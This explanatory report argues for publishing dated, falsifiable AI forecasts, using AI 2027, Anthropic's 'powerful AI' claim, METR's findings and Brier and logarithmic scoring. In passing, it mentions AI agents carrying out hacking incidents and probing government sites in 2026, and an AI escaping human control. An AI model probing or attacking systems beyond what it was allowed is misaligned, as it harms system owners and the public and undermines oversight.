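# The case for publishing dated, falsifiable AI predictions despite the risk of being wrong in public

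## What a dated AI forecast is, and why people argue about publishing one

A dated AI forecast is a claim that a stated event in AI development will happen by a stated time, ideally with a probability attached. Vaguer warnings that advanced AI could come soon are more common. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has published both. Early in 2026, its members wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, "might be built soon". In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

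The November update called it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Anyone can check on 1 January 2028 whether such an AI exists, though people may argue over what counts, whereas the claim that one "might be built soon" can never be proved false. A dated claim also lets other people say how much they disagree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, replied that he put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under".

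Forecasters who publish numbers like these know that critics will hold a wrong forecast against them, and perhaps against everyone who shares their worries. People disagree about whether forecasters should publish anyway, including some who agree about the dangers of AI.

Four people come up throughout this report. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. His colleague Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has said publicly that it expects something like a country of geniuses in a data center by early 2027.

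Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon used to need a lot of defending. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls a 2016 post with 8,500 words of justification for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

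### AGI and AI timelines

An AI timeline is a person's beliefs about when AI will reach a given milestone. People often talk about "timelines" without saying which milestone they mean, and it isn't obvious. Toner mostly avoids the term AGI because experts use it in such different ways that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies. She prefers "human-level AI", which is also vague, but more obviously so.

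AI forecasters predict dates for different milestones. The AI Futures Project defines its version of AGI, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2023, Kokotajlo gave a date for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. An AI might be able to do those jobs and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians. Other forecasters predict the date of an effect in the physical world, or of the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

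The choice of milestone can shift the date by years even when one person supplies all the dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland gave three dates, each the point by which he thought the milestone 50% likely to have arrived:

- **2032 for an automated coder.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
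- **2035 for AGI, in the TED-AI sense.** He was already thinking of moving this to 2034.
- **2036 for superintelligence.** This is an AI whose lead over the best human is twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human.

A headline that gave "Lifland's timeline" as a single year could be four years out without misquoting him.

### The median date and the modal year

A forecaster who is unsure about when an event will happen spreads probability over many years, and can summarize that spread as a single date in more than one way. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. The table gives invented numbers for someone writing in early 2025.

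| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 93% |
| After 2050, or never | 7% | 100% |

The modal year here is 2027, which gets 18%, more than any other single year. The median falls late in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "there is an 82% chance that it won't be 2027". A reader who hears only the first statement will greatly overestimate the forecaster's confidence in 2027.

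The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed to the right: AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive decades from now. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gives some reasons it might arrive late in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Progress might get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. His main reason for considering dates past 2045 is that he might be wrong about everything. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was also skewed to the right. He gave it a 20% chance of arriving by about the end of 2027, 50% by 2032, and 75% only by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040.

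In a skewed distribution, the median can change while the mode stays the same. If the forecaster in the table moves four points from 2028 to "after 2050, or never", the median moves from late 2029 to early 2030, and 2027 is still the most likely year. Anyone who compares the old mode with the new median will report that the forecast moved three years later, even though the median moved by only about half a year and the mode didn't move. The AI Futures Project has accused several newspapers of making this sort of comparison.

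Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median time between the two events. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both stages, reaching the automated coder and getting from there to AGI, have some chance of taking a very long time. A long delay in either stage delays AGI, so the median date for AGI is later than the two stages' medians would suggest when added together.

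### Scenarios

Some forecasters go further and write a near-dated scenario, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years, with events tied to months or years. AI 2027 is the best known. Its title comes from the single most likely year in its authors' forecasts, although their median years were later.

A scenario is a strange kind of forecast because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland said on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth having even when any particular one is unlikely. For example, the team estimated that the goals the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, but it made itself pick something.

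Choosing the most likely event at each step can produce a story that is calmer than the future will probably be. Lifland's example is a story in which each month carries a 3% chance of something really wild. The most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing wild happens, but over 24 months the chance of at least one wild event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, if the months are independent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably erred on the calm side, though he adds that more wild events would have given critics more to attack.

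### The argument for publishing dates

The argument in favour has four premises.

1. People can check a concrete claim against what happens.
2. The prospect of being checked improves forecasts, and the check itself exposes bad ones.
3. Vague warnings escape both the improvement and the exposure.
4. These gains outweigh the cost of being wrong in public.

The AI 2027 team's most direct reason for publishing a dated forecast is that people can check it later. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and say that by "sticking our necks out", and encouraging others to state their disagreements in public, they make it possible to work out years later who was right. Kokotajlo had already published one such forecast, the 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* goes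 through its errors. The post predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that failed to appear. Alexander, who drew up that list, worked on the sequel, AI 2027, and is hardly a neutral judge. But because the 2021 post gives dates, even a hostile reader can check its predictions independently.

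The premise about improvement and exposure combines two effects, and one could occur without the other. Forecasters might take more care because they expect to be checked, or they might be as careless as before and the check would only reveal it. This premise also turns the argument for dating forecasts into an argument for publishing them. A forecaster could write down probabilities privately, score them in 2028 and learn something without risking their reputation, but that would give other people no reason to trust the forecaster more or less.

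A forecaster can still argue about the result of a dated prediction. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. According to the critical forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, nothing close to that happened, and Amodei then said that it was true inside Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. The post calls this obfuscation. Whether or not that is fair, the critic could hold him to a specific number and deadline because his prediction included both.

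Vague warnings give critics nothing specific to dispute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), founders of a company that aims to automate work, wrote that they wanted to engage with people who say their work will destroy the world, but found "no standard argument to respond to". A writer who says only "I don't know when" may still imply a date through the bets he takes and the forecasts he chooses to attack. His readers pick up the date, but if it passes without incident, he can accurately say that he never gave one.

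The last premise is about whether the gains outweigh the losses, and the gains include more than better forecasts. Alexander hoped that AI 2027 would either make a three-to-five-year timeline feel plausible or at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". Lifland believes that many readers did move in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come quickly. Some people also submitted alternative scenarios, but these were less exciting than the team had hoped, and Lifland would have liked more work that built on the original.

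### The argument against

Opponents argue that a missed date discredits the warning as well as the date, and that this partly harms people who never made the forecast. They can hold this view and still accept that dates, unlike vague warnings, can be checked.

One objection to publishing a dated forecast is that the public remembers the year, even if the forecast was a distribution with a long tail. Lifland says that the name AI 2027 helped fix readers' attention on the timeline more than the team had anticipated, and that some people focused on 2027 exactly. Once the year has passed without incident, people may conclude that the worry was foolish rather than early. They would be wrong to infer this, since an AI that escapes human control is no safer if it arrives in 2035, but the objection holds if they infer it anyway.

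The usual comparison is with the boy who cried wolf, and it is apt because the wolf does come in the fable. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the claim that today's systems are close to AGI, fears that nobody will listen "when true AGI does arrive". He also thinks talk of imminent AGI has already done harm by making governments covet the technology and use unreliable systems in war.

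Timing makes the tradeoff worse for forecasters who are worried about AI. If they correctly predict AGI in 2027, they gain credibility when there may be little time left to use it, but if AGI hasn't arrived by then, they lose credibility while the danger is still ahead and being trusted would be useful.

A wrong forecast can also hurt people who didn't make it, such as a safety researcher who has always said that AGI is probably decades away, or an official drafting rules for AI companies. Neither chose the year or got any of the attention it brought, but a public that has stopped believing in the danger may not distinguish worried people who named a date from those who didn't. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning that the person making the decision doesn't bear all of it and so has too little reason to avoid it. The title of AI 2027 drew this complaint in the discussion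 beneath *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI. The complaint was that the name would lose credibility in 2027 in exchange for a short-term gain, at the expense of more cooperative people. On this view, a forecaster's willingness to risk his own reputation isn't enough to justify publishing, because he is risking other people's reputations too.

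## What makes a prediction about AI falsifiable

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to distinguish scientific claims from other claims. He pointed out that a bare claim that something exists somewhere can't be falsified, because nobody can search everywhere. The claim that AGI will arrive one day has the same problem. Adding a deadline makes it falsifiable, but not necessarily easy to check.

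### The four parts of a checkable forecast

A forecast that strangers can check has an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which is a test set in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, included one that has nearly all four in *2025 in AI predictions*. Guive Assadi gave less than a 30% chance that US unemployment would be above 10% for any six-month span in the following five years. He didn't say whose statistics he would use, but the US government publishes a monthly unemployment rate that few people would dispute.

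Taylor had more trouble judging Elon Musk's claim in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. She settled on "mostly false". Scenarios are also hard to judge, because they contain so many events that nobody knows how to count them. A forecaster at the forecasting company FutureSearch found an "unnerving" number of parallels between AI 2027 and real events, including Pentagon contracts with a leading AI company, but had no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came.

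Without a probability, a reader can't tell how bad a miss is. If a forecaster thought an event was 95% likely and it didn't happen, that is a serious error, but an event the forecaster thought 20% likely should fail to happen most of the time. Taylor's collection also includes a 60% forecast that in 2025 one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. None did, and she marked the forecast false, although its author had given that outcome a 40% chance.

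If a prediction has no resolution rule, the argument over what counts comes after the deadline, when both sides know which answer they want. A good rule can make even a vague prediction possible to settle. Michael Druggan bet another forecaster $1,000 on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. People could disagree about what is interesting, but the bettors agreed that the mathematician Daniel Litt will decide.

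### Words in place of numbers

Forecasters often express probabilities in words, and people can agree on the words while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951, Sherman Kent and his colleagues at the CIA wrote in an intelligence estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

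Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12. He reserved "possible" and words like "could" and "might" for things an analyst could neither rule out nor put odds on. By that standard, a company that writes that AGI could arrive by 2027 has given no probability, though many readers will infer one.

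### Why one outcome can't refute a probability

Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to falsify, a problem to which Popper devoted a long chapter. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong, or the other 10% may have come up. Strictly speaking, an outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even a hundred heads in a row don't logically contradict the claim that a coin is fair. Popper answered that scientists follow a practical rule of rejecting a probability claim when they can reproduce results that would be extremely unlikely if the claim were true.

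Anyone can test a probability about a coin by tossing it repeatedly, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once. The more widely an AI forecaster spreads the probability across possible dates, the longer it takes before a failure to arrive counts heavily against the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives separate forecasts from Kokotajlo and Lifland for when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, so he should be badly surprised if it hasn't appeared by then. Lifland's forecast doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

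A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another without refuting either, but only if both have assigned probabilities to the same event, which usually takes some work.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic responded to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan and said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does, works alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and controls laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections.

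Anthropic's forecast had an event and a date, but no number or test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, supplied both in late 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, since he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

Nobody can directly observe that an AI is as clever as a Nobel Prize winner. Greenblatt therefore asked what such an AI could do if a company ran many copies of it at high speed, as Amodei had described, and inferred three abilities:

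- It could do all or virtually all of AI research and development, and without human help it would improve AI at least about as fast as people do.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously had none of these abilities. He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but the July deadline allows for the whole first half. He thought the automation of AI research would be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people at AI companies. Other jobs might take longer, because the AI would first have to learn things specific to each workplace.

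Choosing the probability was harder, because Anthropic had published several versions of the claim. In the document it sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", omitting both "early" and "expect". Yet in the same document it stated flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In its public announcement, Anthropic credited the stronger wording to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei had written there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might also take much longer. Greenblatt thought "we expect" suggested a probability above 50%, and "could" a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He ultimately assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

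His own figure was 6%. He based it mainly on a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found in the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 that length would reach tasks that take a person 16 hours, far short of automating all engineering at an AI company, let alone Nobel-level work in biology. He thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough.

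When two forecasters give different probabilities for the same event, a reader can use the outcome to judge how much to trust each of them. Suppose a reader starts out trusting Anthropic's assumed 50% and Greenblatt's 6% equally. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the deadline, the reader should favour Greenblatt by 94 to 50, or about 65% to 35%, because he gave that outcome a 94% probability and Anthropic gave it 50%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, the reader should favour Anthropic by 50 to 6, or about 89% to 11%. Greenblatt therefore risks losing more of the reader's trust than Anthropic does. He wrote that nobody should change their mind too much because of this one miss, but he thought it very important that people who had made the forecast admit that it was wrong.

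#### The earlier milestones

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027 to find out whether Anthropic was right, because if it was, the world needed to know sooner. He looked for predictions about 2026 that Anthropic would expect to come true and he wouldn't. Apart from a claim about AI-written code, he knew of none from Anthropic, so he built some by adapting the AI 2027 scenario, in which something like powerful AI appears in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was roughly where the scenario had it in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months from that point to reach powerful AI, but a date of March 2027 left only 17, so he shortened the timeline to about 60% of its length.

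| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Complete most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Complete most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | Do all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | Do all or virtually all AI research and development |
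| March 2027 | Not needed | Everything in the description of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row of milestones for March 2026. He wrote that if the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. The milestones are his reconstruction of Anthropic's view, so a miss counts against Anthropic only if the reconstruction is fair.

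It is hard to tell how far down this table Anthropic is. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal.

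Neither figure measures how much faster research engineers became. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By that estimate, a 90% acceleration could mean that Anthropic had already passed the September row. But the estimate is a guess, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, not all of it. METR also found that human researchers still controlled the work and used AI largely as an assistant, which is well short of the February row.

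METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

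The year hasn't gone as Greenblatt expected either. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had already acknowledged one of his errors. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times longer than METR's tests suggested when the results were easy to verify and the work needed few new ideas, but the factor was about 20. He pointed readers to his earlier post, which contained the mistaken prediction.

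#### Whether Anthropic has changed its forecast

Anthropic's March 2025 announcement was still online in late November 2026, with the original sentence in place. Amodei has restated the idea several times since, but with deadlines counted from when he was speaking. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, put powerful AI one to two years away, according to Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*. That would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued for "only a year or two longer", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

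None of these statements withdraws or clearly repeats the 2025 forecast. Someone who goes by the June essay could wait until the middle of 2028, a year after Greenblatt's deadline, before calling the forecast a miss. Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a trend that has run for a decade, but too wide to test a forecast for a specific season.

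### Why "90% of code" is a poor test

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The 90% claim should have been easier to check. Taylor graded it "False in the relevant sense". Greenblatt also thought it hadn't come true, but called the situation somewhat complicated.

Amodei gave no rule for judging whether his prediction had come true. He didn't say whether he meant all the code in the world or only the code at companies like his own, or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes counts as much as a line in a finished product. Greenblatt guessed that by late 2025 AI was writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's shared codebase, and a larger fraction of their single-use scripts. If so, the result even at one company would have depended on which code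 was counted.

Even with an agreed rule, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI is helping. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues. If AI writes every line instantly, the same work takes 80% of the time, which is a speed-up of only 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25). Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's staff had reported gains of about that size, 20% to 40%, while AI was already writing much of their code. In the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one person reported that AI let their team test product ideas more quickly, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

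The amount by which AI speeds up software engineers would be a better test if people could measure it. When Kokotajlo estimated this speed-up for August 2026, he took 1.04x from a METR study as a rough lower bound. Lifland and colleagues reported that a survey of Anthropic's staff that April had given an average of 4x. METR (2026) had criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Counting lines of code is easier, which may be why executives keep quoting the percentage written by AI.

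### When the forecaster is also the judge

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set two goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Greenblatt couldn't tell how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much an ambition. A company that misses a goal can say it aimed high, so setting a goal is less risky than making a forecast.

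In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Readers could disagree about whether the goal was met, since some could consider this much help normal for an intern and others could conclude from it that the system isn't doing research that takes days.

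OpenAI chose the goal, defined what counted as an intern, ran the measurements and announced the result. It may well have been right, but its announcement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from someone with nothing to gain.

A company that judges itself may also lean towards finding that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would bring new obligations. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

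Naming an outside judge in advance, as Druggan did for his bet, would remove much of the problem. But for claims about what happens inside an AI company, the judge also needs to see the evidence and be free to publish it. METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's evidence but could publish only a minority of what it found most useful.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, they hadn't made clear whether their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there wouldn't be any. Greenblatt wrote in his 2026 update that his own forecasts "(mostly? probably?)" ignore aggressive policies to slow AI down, and that this might be a mistake.

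A conditional forecast works like a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. If governments halted AI development in January 2027 and no automated coder appeared, nobody could fairly say the forecasters had been wrong about the technology. But the condition in this case was never entirely true, and became less true during 2026. OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company paused the training of its latest models in September. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

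If any pause at any company cancelled the forecasts, nothing could refute them. Several kinds of evidence should still count:

- **The milestone arrives much earlier than the forecaster thought likely.** Pauses cause delay, so a forecaster whose dates were too late despite the pauses was even further out than it appears.
- **The delay is much longer than the pauses can explain.** A company that stops training for two weeks hasn't lost two years, and a pause at one company excuses even less if a rival was ahead and kept going.
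- **The trend behind the forecast fails while training continues.** Kokotajlo's estimate was that AI made software engineers about twice as fast in August 2026, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. If the gain stayed flat for a year at a company that never paused, his forecast would be in trouble.

The delay is the hardest of these to judge fairly, because someone has to decide how much of it the pauses caused. Forecasters could set a rule beforehand, such as extending the deadline by a month for every month the leading company pauses. This would be crude, since a company can continue its research while it isn't training its largest models. Without a rule like this, though, forecasters would have to decide after the deadline had passed how much of their own error to excuse.

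Many forecasters who are worried about AI want companies to slow down. If their warnings help bring that about, the condition won't be met and their forecasts can't be tested. They could avoid this by forecasting what will happen, pauses included, but each number would then combine a judgement about technology with a guess about politics, and readers couldn't tell from a miss which was wrong. Lifland and colleagues chose the conditional version because they thought it was more informative.

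### Forecasts of extinction

Some dated AI forecasts predict human extinction, which nobody would survive to confirm. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose prediction Taylor recorded in 2025, thought that "the real AI" was about five years away and would lead to human extinction, probably within a few years of its development. Anyone who checks such a forecast will find that it didn't come true, whether the forecaster's reasoning was good or bad.

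Human survival is weak evidence against a forecast that gave extinction a moderate probability. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2035 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, they put the chance of survival at 90% and 99% respectively. Survival to 2035 would therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

The test therefore has to come from earlier events, but many of the obvious ones don't test beliefs about how dangerous AGI would be. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The worried one thinks AGI would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, and the sceptic thinks 2%. Their overall probabilities of extinction from AGI built by 2030 are therefore 20% and 1%. If AGI does arrive by 2030, these rise to 40% and 2%, which still differ by a factor of 20. The automated coder and powerful AI are both milestones of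 this kind, because their arrival dates test beliefs about how fast AI is improving but not about how dangerous it would be.

Signs that people are losing control of AI systems would be more useful. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacking incidents that AI agents carried out in 2026. A worried forecaster might see these as an early form of the behaviour that eventually kills people, while a sceptic might blame badly secured tests. Each can fit the incidents into what they already believed, because neither had to commit to anything beforehand. Before the next incident, they could each write down what an AI would have to do, and by when, to change their minds, as Greenblatt did for Anthropic's forecast.

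## How a dated forecast is scored, and what a miss proves

A single outcome can almost never refute a probability. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score, rather than marking each forecast right or wrong.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

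The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise, so higher scores are better.

Squaring the gap matters because a score based on the plain gap would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. The table shows the average score this forecaster should expect from announcing various probabilities.

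| Announced probability | Plain gap (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The forecaster does best under the plain gap by claiming that the event is impossible, and under the other two rules by announcing 30%.

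The same is true of any belief. If the forecaster believes p and announces q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an event has probability p and the forecaster announces q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The announcement affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. The expected logarithmic score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), also peaks when q equals p, the only point where its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero.

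Brier and logarithmic scoring differ most in how they treat overconfidence. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a logarithmic score of negative infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

Both rules reward honesty only in someone who wants a good score. A forecaster who wants attention may still do better by exaggerating.

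### How little one miss shows

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives it 10%.

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI hasn't arrived | 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.5 to 1 for B |
| AGI has arrived | 0.36 | 0.81 | 4 to 1 for A |

A gave "no AGI" a 60% chance and B gave it 90%. If AGI hasn't arrived, A's Brier score is sixteen times as high as B's (lower is better). The strength of the evidence, however, depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one forecaster thought the outcome than the other did. That ratio is only 1.5, so a reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour B by 60% to 40%. If AGI does arrive, the same reader should favour A by 80% to 20%.

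The lopsidedness comes from B's low probability, as it did with Greenblatt's 6%. The logarithmic score reflects this better than the Brier score. If AGI hasn't arrived, A scores −0.51 and B scores −0.11, a difference equal to the natural logarithm of 1.5, apart from rounding.

Real disagreements can be even harder to settle. Suppose the AI Futures Project's "likely" for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 means 60%, and Zvi Mowshowitz's "under 50%" means 45%. The result would favour Mowshowitz by 1.4 to 1 if no such AI had arrived by the end of the year, and the project by 1.3 to 1 if one had, so readers would learn almost nothing about who forecasts better.

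A long list of predictions provides more evidence than a single one. If forecaster A gave each of many events a 40% chance, forecaster B gave each a 10% chance, and B's probabilities were accurate, it would take about 13 events on average for the evidence to favour B by 20 to 1. If A's were accurate, it would take about ten to favour A that strongly. This assumes that the events are independent, which events in AI usually aren't. A chip shortage could hold back benchmark scores, revenue and the size of training runs, so a forecaster who missed all three might have made only one mistake.

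This is why predictions about the years before AGI, like the milestones that Greenblatt built for Anthropic's forecast, are so useful.

A single miss can still prove a lot if the forecaster was confident. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7x or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that the speed-up was 1.7x. Anyone who had given this a 20% chance would have beaten the model on this one question by a likelihood ratio of at least 5 to 1. Less than three months after making the forecast, the project's members concluded that something in their model was wrong and started looking for it. The miss is itself uncertain, though, because it depends on METR's numbers. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall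 acceleration were anything from 1.3x to 3x, and the share it attributed to AI, about 80%, was a guess.

### How the AI Futures Project grades AI 2027

AI 2027 contains plenty of intermediate predictions, but most of them are single numbers without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Its authors use another method, which they describe in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

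1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the story or going in another direction. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

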